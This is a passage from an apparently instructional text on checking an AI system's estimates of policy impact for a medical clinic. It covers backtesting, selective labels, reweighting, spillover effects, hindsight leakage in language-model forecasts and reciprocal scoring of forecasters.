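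A method that corrects its predictions with the known outcomes had almost no bias in the same data, though it was no more precise than using the known outcomes alone. The clinic should therefore follow a random sample of patients under each policy until the later outcome is known, and use their outcomes to correct the proxy.

Error in an estimated rate carries through to the score. Suppose the clinic's estimate that 1% of missed appointments lead to worsened illness comes from 20 cases among 2,000. B's 1.08-point advantage on illness depends on this rate, and A is the better option if the true rate is below 0.74%. With 20 cases, the standard deviation of the estimate on the log scale is about 1/√20 = 0.22. If the errors are log-normal and centred on the estimate, there is a 9% chance that A is better.

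This figure assumes missed appointments are a perfect surrogate. Suppose estimates based on missed appointments were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 in past policy changes at several clinics, a standard deviation of 0.41 on the log scale. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(0.22² + 0.41²) = 0.46. The chance that A is better rises to 26%, and the 95% interval for B's lead runs from −0.36 to 1.88 points. If the past estimates were also too low or too high on average, the clinic should correct the 1.08 points for that bias before calculating the interval.

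## Backtesting the score on historical decisions

A backtest runs the estimator on past decisions, using only the information available at the time. It can test every component that has a recorded outcome, and the clinic does not have to wait a year for the results.

### Running the test

Suppose the clinic belongs to a network of 40 clinics, several of which have already switched from text messages (Option A) to phone calls (Option B). A validator could proceed as follows:

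1. Fix a rule for choosing decisions before looking at any results, such as "every change of reminder policy in the network from 2016 to 2023". The rule should cover changes that a clinic abandoned after a month.
2. Freeze the information. For each decision, the estimator gets the booking records and medical evidence as they stood on that date, so that no later information leaks in.
3. Have the estimator score every option that was open, including those the clinic rejected, and store all the components.
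4. Compare the stored components with the records, over a period and by a measure chosen in advance.

The records show only what happened under the option each clinic chose. Suppose a clinic of 10,000 patients switched to phone calls, and its rate of missed appointments fell from 10% to 5.2%. If the calls caused the whole fall of 4.8 percentage points, they prevented 4.8 illnesses, worth 0.86 points of the score. That exceeds the 0.80 points of additional lost time, so the switch was right. But if the rate also fell from 10% to 9% at clinics that kept sending texts, subtracting that fall leaves only 3.8 percentage points due to the calls. These are worth 0.68 points of the score, less than the lost time, so A was the better option. Economists call this correction difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the calls the clinic would have followed the same trend as the others.

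### Outcomes that past decisions hid

Sometimes a past decision determines whether an outcome exists, as when doctors withdrew life support from the coma patients. Bail is the standard example, because a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) traces the problem to data that come from the same decision system the new one is meant to improve.

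Judges also know things that aren't in the files. If they release only teenagers who are not in gangs, and the files don't record gang membership, then jailed teenagers are riskier than released ones with identical files. A model that predicts well for the released group may therefore greatly underestimate the risk of the jailed group. A validator can still test a stricter rule, because everyone it would newly jail was released and has a recorded outcome. But a more lenient rule can't be tested this way, since it would release people whose outcomes nobody knows.

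The clinic's records have selective labels too. If nurses order follow-up tests only for patients who worry them, the records will show illness getting worse mainly among those patients.

A backtest on only the cases with recorded outcomes can miss a model's errors on the rest. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) studied calls about 47,305 children to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The outcome was whether the authorities placed the child outside the home within two years, and it was recorded only if staff decided to investigate. In a partly artificial version of the data, every call that staff dismissed was set to be harmless. A model trained on the investigated calls did badly on the dismissed ones, but the problem was visible only when the test set included them. In the real data, the model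 mostly agreed with staff about the calls they confidently dismissed.

If a validator fills in the missing outcomes by assumption, the backtest result depends on that assumption. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compared five ways of filling them in and found that the choice of method changed the predictions more than the choice of model type did. The validator should therefore run the backtest under several assumptions and report all the results.

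### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction, which uses the differences between judges instead of guessing the missing outcomes. Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 randomly assigned cases.

1. Find the more lenient judge. She releases 900 defendants, and 180 of them fail to return to court.
2. Rank those 900 by the model's predicted risk.
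3. Remove the riskiest until the number released matches the stricter judge's. He releases 700, so the model jails another 200. Suppose 100 of these had failed to return, which leaves 80 failures among the remaining 700.
4. Compare the failures. The stricter judge also released 700 defendants, and 120 of them failed to return.

At the same release rate, failures are 8% of all cases with the model and 12% with the stricter judge, and both figures are based entirely on observed outcomes.

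The method needs judges who differ in leniency and receive comparable cases. If the stricter judge handled more serious charges, the four-point gap could reflect his defendants rather than his judgement. The method also cannot test release rates above the lenient judge's, such as 95%. Each judge must also have decided enough cases. With 100 cases per judge instead of 1,000, the comparison would be 8 failures against 12, which could easily be chance.

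The result also reflects the combined decisions of the lenient judge and the model, because the 100 defendants she jailed stay in jail. Suppose the model alone would have released 40 of those 100 and 660 of the defendants she released, and that 70 of the 660 failed to return. The model's total would then be between 70 and 110, depending on how many of the 40 would have failed to return. Even 110 is below the stricter judge's 120, so the model still does better in this case.

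### Instrumental variables and bounds

Contraction compares decisions at a given release rate, but an impact score needs the probability itself. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets released but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Let D be 1 if the defendant is released, Y be 1 if the defendant would fail to return, Z be the judge and X the recorded characteristics. Under an additional condition,

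P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(D × Y, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X).

With two judges and no recorded characteristics, this is the difference in the share of defendants released who then fail, divided by the difference in release rates:

(0.18 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.30.

But 30% cannot be the failure rate for all defendants. Even if all 100 people the lenient judge jailed would have failed to return, the total would be only 280 in 1,000, or 28%.

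Chen and colleagues' additional condition is that the unrecorded factors that make judges disagree about a defendant are unrelated to the defendant's risk. The formula went wrong because these judges disagree mainly about risky people. If the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge would, 30% is the failure rate among the 200 defendants in every 1,000 whom only the lenient judge would release. That figure is useful for judging a small change in policy, but it would badly overstate the harm from releasing everyone.

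Chen and colleagues call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong and derive bounds that don't need the additional condition. In this example, the lenient judge's cases imply an overall failure rate between 18%, if none of the people she jailed would have failed, and 28%, if all of them would have. The stricter judge's cases imply a rate between 12% and 42%. Because cases are assigned randomly, both ranges describe the same population, so the rate must be between 18% and 28%. A judge who released 98% of defendants would narrow the range to two percentage points.

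A validator who wants a single number instead of bounds can extrapolate. Among released defendants, 17% fail under the stricter judge and 20% under the lenient one. A straight line through those points gives about 21% if everyone were released. This estimate is within the bounds, but it assumes the trend stays straight over the last tenth of defendants, who are probably the riskiest.

### Reweighting logged decisions

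When past decisions depended on recorded characteristics, a validator can correct for this with inverse-probability weighting. Each case is weighted by 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient received the same option. A patient who received a phone call, and had a one-in-five chance of receiving one, therefore counts as five patients.

Suppose a clinic had 1,000 older patients and 1,000 younger ones. Its receptionists phoned 80% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones, and texted the rest.

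| | Older patients | Younger patients | Unweighted rate | Weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoned | 16 of 800 missed | 12 of 200 missed | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Texted | 10 of 200 missed | 120 of 800 missed | 13.0% | 10.0% |

For phone calls, the weighted number of missed appointments is 16 / 0.8 + 12 / 0.2 = 80 among 2,000 patients, or 4%. Without weighting, calls appear to cut missed appointments by 10.2 percentage points, when the true effect is 6. At the clinic, that error would raise B's advantage on illness from 1.08 to 1.84 points.

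Weighting fails for options that nobody took and works poorly for options that people rarely took. If the receptionists had never phoned a younger patient, the weight would be 1/0, and the only evidence about calls would be the older patients' rate of 2%. If they had phoned 1% of younger patients, ten people would represent 1,000, and the estimate for calls would be 1% if none of the ten missed an appointment and 6% if one did.

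De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal under selective labels, because experts agree on the clearest cases. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so no weighting can recover how they would have behaved if released. They propose accepting the experts' prediction as the outcome where experts are nearly unanimous, and weighting the remaining cases. This assumes the experts are right, which no one can confirm from the data. Weighting also fails if the receptionists relied on something they never recorded, such as how forgetful a patient sounded.

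A clinic can make its future backtests easier by leaving some decisions to chance. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, cites a result by Kilbertus and colleagues that a fixed cut-off can leave later policies permanently worse than they could be, and that a partly random policy lets a decision-maker learn the best one. In the simpler case Wei analyses, where all applicants look alike, a decision-maker who cares about the long-run average should always accept some of them, whatever the results so far. One who discounts the future may do best to stop accepting anyone, after which no new outcomes appear.

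If the clinic kept sending texts to a random 5% of patients after switching to calls, it would have 500 patients under A. It could estimate A's rate of missed appointments to within about 2.6 percentage points, but it would learn almost nothing about illness.

Without such variation, an estimator that learns from its own past decisions can drift. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an example in which everyone in two groups has the favourable outcome, but the model accepts only the smaller group, a tenth of the population. Retraining on the accepted people pushes the model to its most extreme setting, whereas retraining on everyone would make it neutral between the groups. The paper's alternative method assumes the worst plausible outcome for rejected cases, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of the one that full data would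 produce. A backtest that retrains the estimator year by year should check for this kind of drift.

### Testing against an experiment

A stronger test uses a setting where a randomised experiment has already measured the effect. The validator runs the estimator on only observational data, in which people were not assigned at random, and checks whether the estimate matches the experimental result.

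The economist Robert LaLonde ran this test on statistical methods in 1986. In the 1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration had randomly assigned disadvantaged workers in the US to a temporary supported job or to a control group. Among men, the programme raised annual earnings by $886. LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time. The unadjusted comparison with one survey gave an estimated loss of more than $15,000, because the men in the survey were much better off to begin with. Adjusted estimates varied widely, and some that passed the usual statistical checks were still far from the experimental result.

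In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied 445 men for whom they had two years of earlier earnings. The experimental effect for these men was $1,794, which was also the target in the surrogate test on job training. Dehejia and Wahba compared participants with survey members who had a similar estimated probability of joining the programme, and estimated effects of roughly $1,500 to $1,800. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd later showed that this success depended heavily on which men and which variables the analysis included.

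Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the data in 2024. Modern methods gave similar estimates once the groups overlapped well, but the methods also showed an "effect" on earnings before the programme began, which the programme could not have caused. A method can therefore produce the right estimate in a benchmark without having removed the bias. The clinic should include this kind of placebo test, for instance by using the system to estimate the effect of phone calls on appointments missed before the calls started.

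To build its own benchmark, the clinic could collect trials of text and phone reminders and give the system observational records from similar clinics. The system must not have had access to the published results. If it picked the better option in 24 of 30 trials, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 61% to 92%. The benchmark would still mostly test predictions about missed appointments, since few reminder trials are large enough to measure illness.

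### Effects that spill over

Diffuse effects also make backtesting harder, because a decision about one patient may affect others. If phone calls prompt patients to ring back, the line may be busy for everyone, including those who got a text.

Suppose the share of patients who lose time each week is

0.2 + 0.5 × last week's share + 0.2 × the share of patients phoned.

The share settles at 80% if the clinic phones everyone and at 40% if it phones no one. If it phones a random half, the share settles at 70% among phoned patients and 50% among the others. Comparing the two groups directly therefore gives a difference of 20 points rather than 40, and an estimate of 0.40 points of additional lost time instead of 0.80.

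Causal message passing tries to recover the full effect from how outcomes change over time. It summarises outcomes and treatments in each period, learns a rule that predicts the next period from the current one, and applies that rule repeatedly to predict what would happen if everyone, or no one, were treated. In the example, the clinic would learn the equation above while gradually increasing the share of patients it phones. The method does not require knowing who affects whom, but the underlying mechanism must keep the same form over time because the data are otherwise too incomplete. Shirani, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Validate Counterfactual Estimations in the Presence of General Network Interference?*, count the possible treatment schedules. If ten clinics can each switch policy every week for 12 weeks, there are 2¹²⁰ possible schedules, and only one ever happens.

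In *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026) tested the method on two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 service providers, comparable to drivers in a ride-sharing service. Providers who share customers affect one another. The researchers benchmarked the method against one that uses the recorded links between providers and customers.

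| Experiment and metric | Ignoring spillovers | Using the recorded links | Causal message passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first metric | Positive, significant | Negative | Negative, significant |
| A, second metric | Positive | Negative | Negative, significant |
| A, main metric | Negative | Positive, significant | Positive, significant |
| B, first metric | Positive | Positive | Positive, significant |
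| B, second metric | Positive, significant | Positive | Positive |
| B, main metric | Positive | Negative | Negative |

A rise in the main metric means it got worse, so an analysis of experiment A that ignored spillovers would have missed a significant harm. Ignoring spillovers made the estimate for the first metric too high in both experiments, as economic theory predicted.

The two methods that allow for spillovers match in direction on all six results but in significance on only three. An impact score depends on the sizes of effects, which Tan and colleagues don't report. Their test therefore provides no evidence that causal message passing gets magnitudes right. They acknowledge that neither method supplies the true effect. Agreement between the two methods is more informative than agreement between two similar raters, since one method relies on the links and the other on timing, but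 both could still be wrong.

### Reviews of official estimates

Regulators have predicted the impacts of their rules for decades, so reviewers have many forecasts to check. In 2000, Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, most of them from US agencies. They counted a prediction as accurate if it was within 25% of the later estimate. Predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

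For rules from the US environmental and workplace-safety agencies, predictions of the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, showed no such tendency. They were often accurate, and when they were wrong, they were about as likely to be too low as too high. Most of the error in the totals came from quantities. If a regulator expects 100 factories to spend $1 million each, but 40 of them have already installed the equipment or never comply, the total is $60 million instead of $100 million, even though the unit cost is right. The benefits also shrink, so the ratio of benefits to costs hardly changes, but a review that looked only at costs would make the rule seem a better bargain than predicted.

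Harrington and colleagues blame these errors partly on incomplete compliance and partly on the difficulty of setting the baseline. Reviewers face the same difficulty afterwards, because they have to estimate what firms would have done without the rule. If the predicted and later figures use different baselines, the gap between them is not a forecasting error. The clinic should therefore store the baseline with each prediction and check the number of people affected separately from the harm per person.

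### Which cases enter the test

That review covered only rules for which someone had produced a later cost study, and such rules may not be typical. The risk of an unrepresentative sample is greater when people choose cases from memory. Suppose the estimator gave each of 100 past policy changes a 10% chance of failing, and ten failed, so its forecasts were perfectly calibrated. If managers remember eight of the failures and four of the successes, 67% of the cases in the backtest are failures, and the estimator looks far too optimistic. An estimator that predicted failure for every change would do much better on the same 12 cases.

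A fixed selection rule prevents this only if the list of decisions is complete. The validator should build the list from board minutes or software logs rather than from reports of how the changes turned out, and publish the number of cases left out for lack of data. The strength of the evidence also depends on how independent the cases are. If 20 of the 40 clinics switched to phone calls in the spring of 2020, the pandemic affected them all, so they provide far less evidence than 20 separate decisions would.

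Some new decisions have no precedent, whatever rule is used to select past cases. In the past, the network's receptionists made the reminder calls. If the new system uses a synthetic voice and patients hang up on it, the record of those calls is a poor guide to how many appointments they will miss. The record may be a better guide to the probability that a missed appointment delays treatment, provided that the same kinds of patients miss appointments. The clinic can rely on the backtest for that probability and run a small trial of the synthetic voice to measure its effect on missed appointments.

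## Keeping hindsight out of a backtest

The clinic can easily freeze its records at the date of each past decision. Keeping later information out of the system is much harder, because it is an AI model trained on text written years after those decisions. Information from after the decision date that reaches the system is called leakage, and it makes the system look more accurate than it will be on new decisions.

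### How later knowledge gets in

**Training data.** Developers publish a training cutoff for each model, the date when its training text supposedly ends. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. It normally denied knowing about later events, but when told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. They give only this example and don't estimate how often models know more than their cutoffs imply. They recommend using the model's release date instead, although developers can add later news to a model's standing instructions.

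An estimator that searches the web needs pages as they stood on the decision date, and search engines' date filters do not ensure this. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January to September 2024. The search returned a page dated 14 January that mentioned the prize, although the committee did not announce it until October.

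In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-limited searches reveal what happened later. They ran such searches for 393 resolved questions from Metaculus. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and at least one that revealed it or gave strong evidence for it for 71%. DuckDuckGo's figures were 55% and 81%. Some pages leaked later information because they had changed since publication, and others because they had a sidebar of recent headlines. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For example, a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and mentions no war answers a question from 2021 about whether there would be one by 2024.

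El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 93 questions whose answers had appeared in Google's search results. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong evidence or the answer. The difference overstates the effect of leakage on a typical backtest, because every question had a known leak and the model saw the leaking pages without the dozens of clean ones around them. Leakage was also worse for older questions. About 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021 and 2022 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025. A clinic that studies delayed effects needs old decisions, for which leakage is worst.

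**The choice of questions can reveal their answers.** A validator in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, because the answer is now known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a yes could not be known yet, and a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that answers could be deduced this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another.

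Questions written after the event can give away the answer. One dataset, generated from news stories, includes a question about whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. They also trained a small 2021 language model on such questions without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, the same kind of model scored only 55% and 59%.

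This error is easy to make when effects are delayed. Suppose a validator asks in October 2026 whether patients whose treatment was delayed in 2023 will get worse before 2030, and keeps only the questions that already have an answer. Every remaining answer is yes, because nobody can confirm a no until 2030. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. Here, the validator should ask whether each patient got worse within one year.

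**Human raters.** People who know an outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%, while those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%. In a follow-up, telling people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome did not remove the bias. Nurses who estimate a patient's risk for the backtest should therefore work from files that stop at the decision date.

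### Asking the model what it remembers

One way to look for leakage in a model's memory is to ask for the outcome without supplying any evidence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure, lookahead propensity (LAP), is

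LAP = P(up) + P(down),

where each term is the probability the model assigns to that answer. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when news of a government loan sent its shares up by as much as 318%, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999.

Gao and colleagues then asked the model to classify news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares, scored as 1, 0 or −1. They fitted

next-day return = φ × forecast + η × LAP + δ × (forecast × LAP),

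with adjustments for each company and date. If the model uses its memory when it forecasts, its forecasts should work better where LAP is high, so δ should be positive. They ran the same test on forecasts of companies' capital spending, which the model made from transcripts of calls with investors.

| | Share returns | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before the cutoff | 91,357 | 106,994 |
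| Change in outcome per step of the forecast, in percentage points | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Increase in that effect when LAP rises by one standard deviation | 0.067 (32%) | 0.065 (12%) |
| t-statistic for δ before the cutoff | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| t-statistic for δ after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

Gao and colleagues say that the test can show whether memory contributes to the forecasts' accuracy, but not how much, so the 32% and 12% are not memory's share of that accuracy. The results could also have another explanation, because a model probably remembers dramatic days best, and on those days the headlines would predict larger price changes even for a forecaster with no memory. The results after the cutoff cannot rule this out, because LAP was then almost zero in every case and so hardly varied. The remembered direction, P(up) − P(down), is more convincing evidence of memory, because it predicted returns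 by itself even though the prompt contained no news.

The clinic can ask its system, without showing it any records, whether missed appointments at a named clinic fell after March 2019. If the system confidently answers that they rose or fell, that case is suspect.

### Why accuracy before and after the cutoff is a poor guide

A simpler check is whether accuracy drops after the cutoff. It would have shown no drop in Gao and colleagues' data, where each step of the forecast predicted a 0.44-point return in 2024, after the cutoff, compared with 0.21 points before it.

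The check can also give a false positive. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, although they could not have memorised any answers. A model's training data is more informative about the months just after its cutoff than about later ones, and this legitimate advantage produces the same pattern as leakage.

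Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate the two. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1, and more questions of the same kind would not narrow the range. The validator needs outside information, such as a second model that has not seen the outcomes. The leakage is then a difference-in-differences, as in the comparison between clinics:

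leakage = (target's score after − before) − (control's score after − before),

adjusted Brier score = measured score + leakage.

Suppose the clinic's system scores 0.12 before its cutoff and 0.20 after it, while a clean control scores 0.18 and 0.21 on the same questions. The system's score worsened by 0.08 and the control's by 0.03, so the estimated leakage is 0.05 and the adjusted pre-cutoff score is 0.17. This works only if both models' legitimate knowledge goes out of date at the same rate. Without a control, the validator can look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since legitimate knowledge should go out of date gradually. The jump measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it does not justify adjusting the whole score.

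Even partial memory matters. Zhang and Stadie model a leaked forecast as

P = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w is the strength of the memory. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the squared error shrinks by (1 − w)². With w = 0.5, three quarters of the squared error disappears. An impact score is affected too. If the system would honestly predict 20 illnesses where ten occurred, the same memory would bring the prediction down to 15.

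### Planting a leak to test the method

Zhang and Stadie checked their method by creating a leak of known size. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens of text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions and the other's omitted them. For each of 988 questions, they randomly chose to include 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 such documents.

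With no documents, the two copies' Brier scores were nearly the same. One document improved the informed copy's score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. An average rate of leakage can therefore hide a large effect on surprising outcomes, which are often the most important ones for an impact score to predict.

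The test for a jump found the leak at the right date but estimated its size at 0.052, when the true average was 0.024. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", so the informed copy learned to lean towards "no". This hurt its forecasts after the cutoff and made the earlier ones look better by comparison. The method is therefore more reliable for finding leakage than for correcting a score.

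With GPT-5 as the control, none of five current models showed significant leakage, but the test could not reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. For one of the five, using the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control instead raised the estimate to 0.055, which shows how a weak control can create apparent leakage. A comparison of GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time did find a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. But only 60 questions fell on one side of that date, and Zhang and Stadie caution that the jump does not measure leakage across the whole backtest.

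### Models trained on text up to a fixed date

The most direct remedy is a model that has never read about the outcomes. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens of web text, selected by the date a crawler saved each page. They also used documents from each model's cutoff year to build the examples that teach it to follow instructions.

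Yan and colleagues used the models to predict share returns from 61,290 headlines. When the previous year's model scored each year's headlines, a one-standard-deviation rise in the forecast predicted a return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model scored every year, the figure was 0.330, about 17% more. They also isolated the difference between the two sets of forecasts and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in it predicted a further 0.264 points, so the later model's extra knowledge did carry information about returns.

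For *NoLBERT*, Kakhbod and Li (2025) trained a much smaller model, with 109 million parameters, only on text from 1976 to 1995. They tested it on 20 words whose meanings have changed, such as "token", which used to mean a gesture of gratitude and now also means a unit of cryptocurrency. On average, the model gave the right word about 16 times as much probability in a sentence with the older meaning as in one with the newer meaning. NoLBERT converts text into numbers for other statistical models to use, so it could not run the clinic's score without further training.

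In both projects, keeping the dates clean makes the models less capable. The DatedGPT models score between 23% and 26% on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25%. Kakhbod and Li acknowledge that small dated models represent text less precisely and can't handle long documents. If a dated model predicts the clinic network's past badly, the clinic's far stronger system might still do well. If the dated model predicts it well, that would not show that the stronger system is free of leakage. A dated model would also be a poor control for Zhang and Stadie's method, for the same reason as GPT-3.5-Turbo.

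### Choosing a method for delayed effects

The alternatives keep the estimator that the clinic wants to test, but each has its own cost.

| Method | Main weakness | Evidence about illness a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Test only on outcomes after the model's release | Few cases and short horizons | None in the first year |
| Mask names and dates | The model may still recognise the case | Available now, but open to doubt |
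| Use a model with dated training text | Tests a much weaker estimator | Available now, but about another model |
| Register predictions and score them later | The clinic has to wait | Sound, after a year |

Suppose the system's model came out in January 2026 and the clinic tests it in October. Nine months of new decisions can cover thousands of appointments, but none has a full year of follow-up. The clinic has to start again each time it adopts a newer model. Paleka and colleagues point out that this window is shrinking for leading models, because training cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and new models arrive faster.

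Masking lets the clinic use old decisions. Gao and colleagues consider it only a partial remedy, and cite work in which models still recalled economic figures after masking. Masking should work better for the clinic's patients, whose records were never on the web, than for Kodak. But it can't remove what the model has learned from later trials of phone reminders, and hiding the date may hide information the estimate depends on, such as the start of the pandemic.

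For delayed effects, the best choice is to register predictions in advance. The clinic stores the system's predictions for each patient now, with the date, the model version and the formula, where nobody can edit them. It scores the predictions about missed appointments within weeks and those about illnesses next year. The clinic may have replaced the system by then, so it should have each new version predict the registered outcomes that are still unknown when that version is introduced.

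While it waits, the clinic could test an older open model on recent decisions. Llama-3.3-70B came out in December 2024, so it can't have memorised the outcomes of policy changes from early 2025, and a full year of those outcomes is already available. The model is weaker than the current system but much stronger than DatedGPT.

### Checking a reported backtest

Leakage usually flatters an estimator. If a backtest doesn't rule it out, the reported accuracy is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate. A reader can ask:

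1. Did the outcomes occur after the model's release? A stated training cutoff is not enough.
2. If the estimator could search, did it see copies of pages saved before the outcome? A date filter offers little protection.
3. Who wrote the questions, and when? Every possible answer should have been confirmable by the test date, and a model that sees only the wording should do no better than the base rate.
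4. Did the people who rated the cases, or adjusted the estimator's settings, know the outcomes?
5. Did anyone ask the model to recall the outcomes without evidence, and do the results hold for the cases it could not recall?
6. If the report says it found no leakage, how much could it have detected? A test that can find only effects above 0.05 can't support a claimed advantage of 0.03 in Brier score.
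7. If the report adjusts its scores, is the control model clean, and does its knowledge go out of date as quickly as the target's?
8. How long after the decisions did the clean outcomes occur? If they all came within three months, they are no evidence about illness next year.

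## Scoring forecasters against each other when a question will never resolve

Registering predictions helps only if someone later records the outcome. If the clinic phones all its patients (Option B), nobody will learn how many would have fallen ill if it had texted them instead (Option A). The clinic can't pay experts based on how accurately they predict that number, so the experts have little reason to work hard at it.

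*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes paying forecasters for predicting one another. The organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them into two separate groups and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The closer the prediction, the larger the prize. Forecasters who expect the other group to look for the true answer should look for it too. At the clinic, two groups of nurses could estimate how many illnesses phone calls prevent. The system's figure is six, and B is the better policy if the true figure is above 4.4.

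### When honest effort pays

Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with little effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If all of them say 0, anyone who switches alone loses the prize. The same is true of 100 million and 500 million, so all three answers are equilibria, and agreement doesn't reveal how much work went into the answer.

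Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by assuming that Anna always does the modelling, that Bob and Charlie know someone does, that the prize is large enough, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. They conclude that 500 million is then the only equilibrium, even with a million other forecasters.

This doesn't follow from the rules of the example. If Bob and Charlie both say 0 while Anna says 500 million, neither can win by switching alone. One honest forecaster can't move a group's median either. With two groups of twelve, if everyone except Anna says 0, both medians are 0 and everyone except Anna gets the full prize. The argument holds only if most of each group make an effort and expect the other group to do the same.

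The paper's more general model assumes that forecasters also care about the truth. A forecaster chooses a forecast f and an effort e to maximise

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e),

where θ is the truth, f̄ is the others' average forecast and C(e) is the cost of effort. The size of the prize is π, and α is how much the forecaster cares about being right. Effort buys a more precise private estimate of θ. If everyone's estimate is unbiased and nobody has other information, a forecaster's own estimate is also the best guess of f̄, so reporting it is the best choice on both counts. A larger prize then justifies more effort.

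### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Asking for two ordinary forecasts, one for each policy, and subtracting them does not isolate the policy's effect. Karger and colleagues explain why with the example of a mask mandate, which a government is more likely to impose when deaths are high.

Suppose a severe and a mild epidemic are equally likely. Without a mandate, 400,000 people would die in the severe one and 200,000 in the mild one, and a mandate cuts deaths by 10% in either. The government imposes it with probability 0.8 if the epidemic is severe and 0.2 if it is mild. A perfectly informed forecaster would predict

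deaths if there is a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000

deaths if there is none: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000.

The mandate appears to cost 84,000 lives, although it would save 30,000 on average.

Karger and colleagues instead ask how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately and nothing else changed. The forecaster no longer has to consider what would lead the government to act, and answers 270,000 in this example. The researchers subtract this from a baseline forecast of how many people will actually die. But they acknowledge that the baseline includes the chance that the government imposes a mandate anyway. Here the baseline is 282,000, so the estimated effect is only 12,000 lives. The clinic should therefore specify both policies as phoning everyone from Monday and texting everyone for the whole year.

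### A test on questions with known answers

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues recruited 1,479 people online and kept 1,284 after exclusions such as failed attention checks. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and temperatures. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the control group entered a lottery for the same prizes.

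| Group | People | Error of best estimate | Error across five percentiles | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
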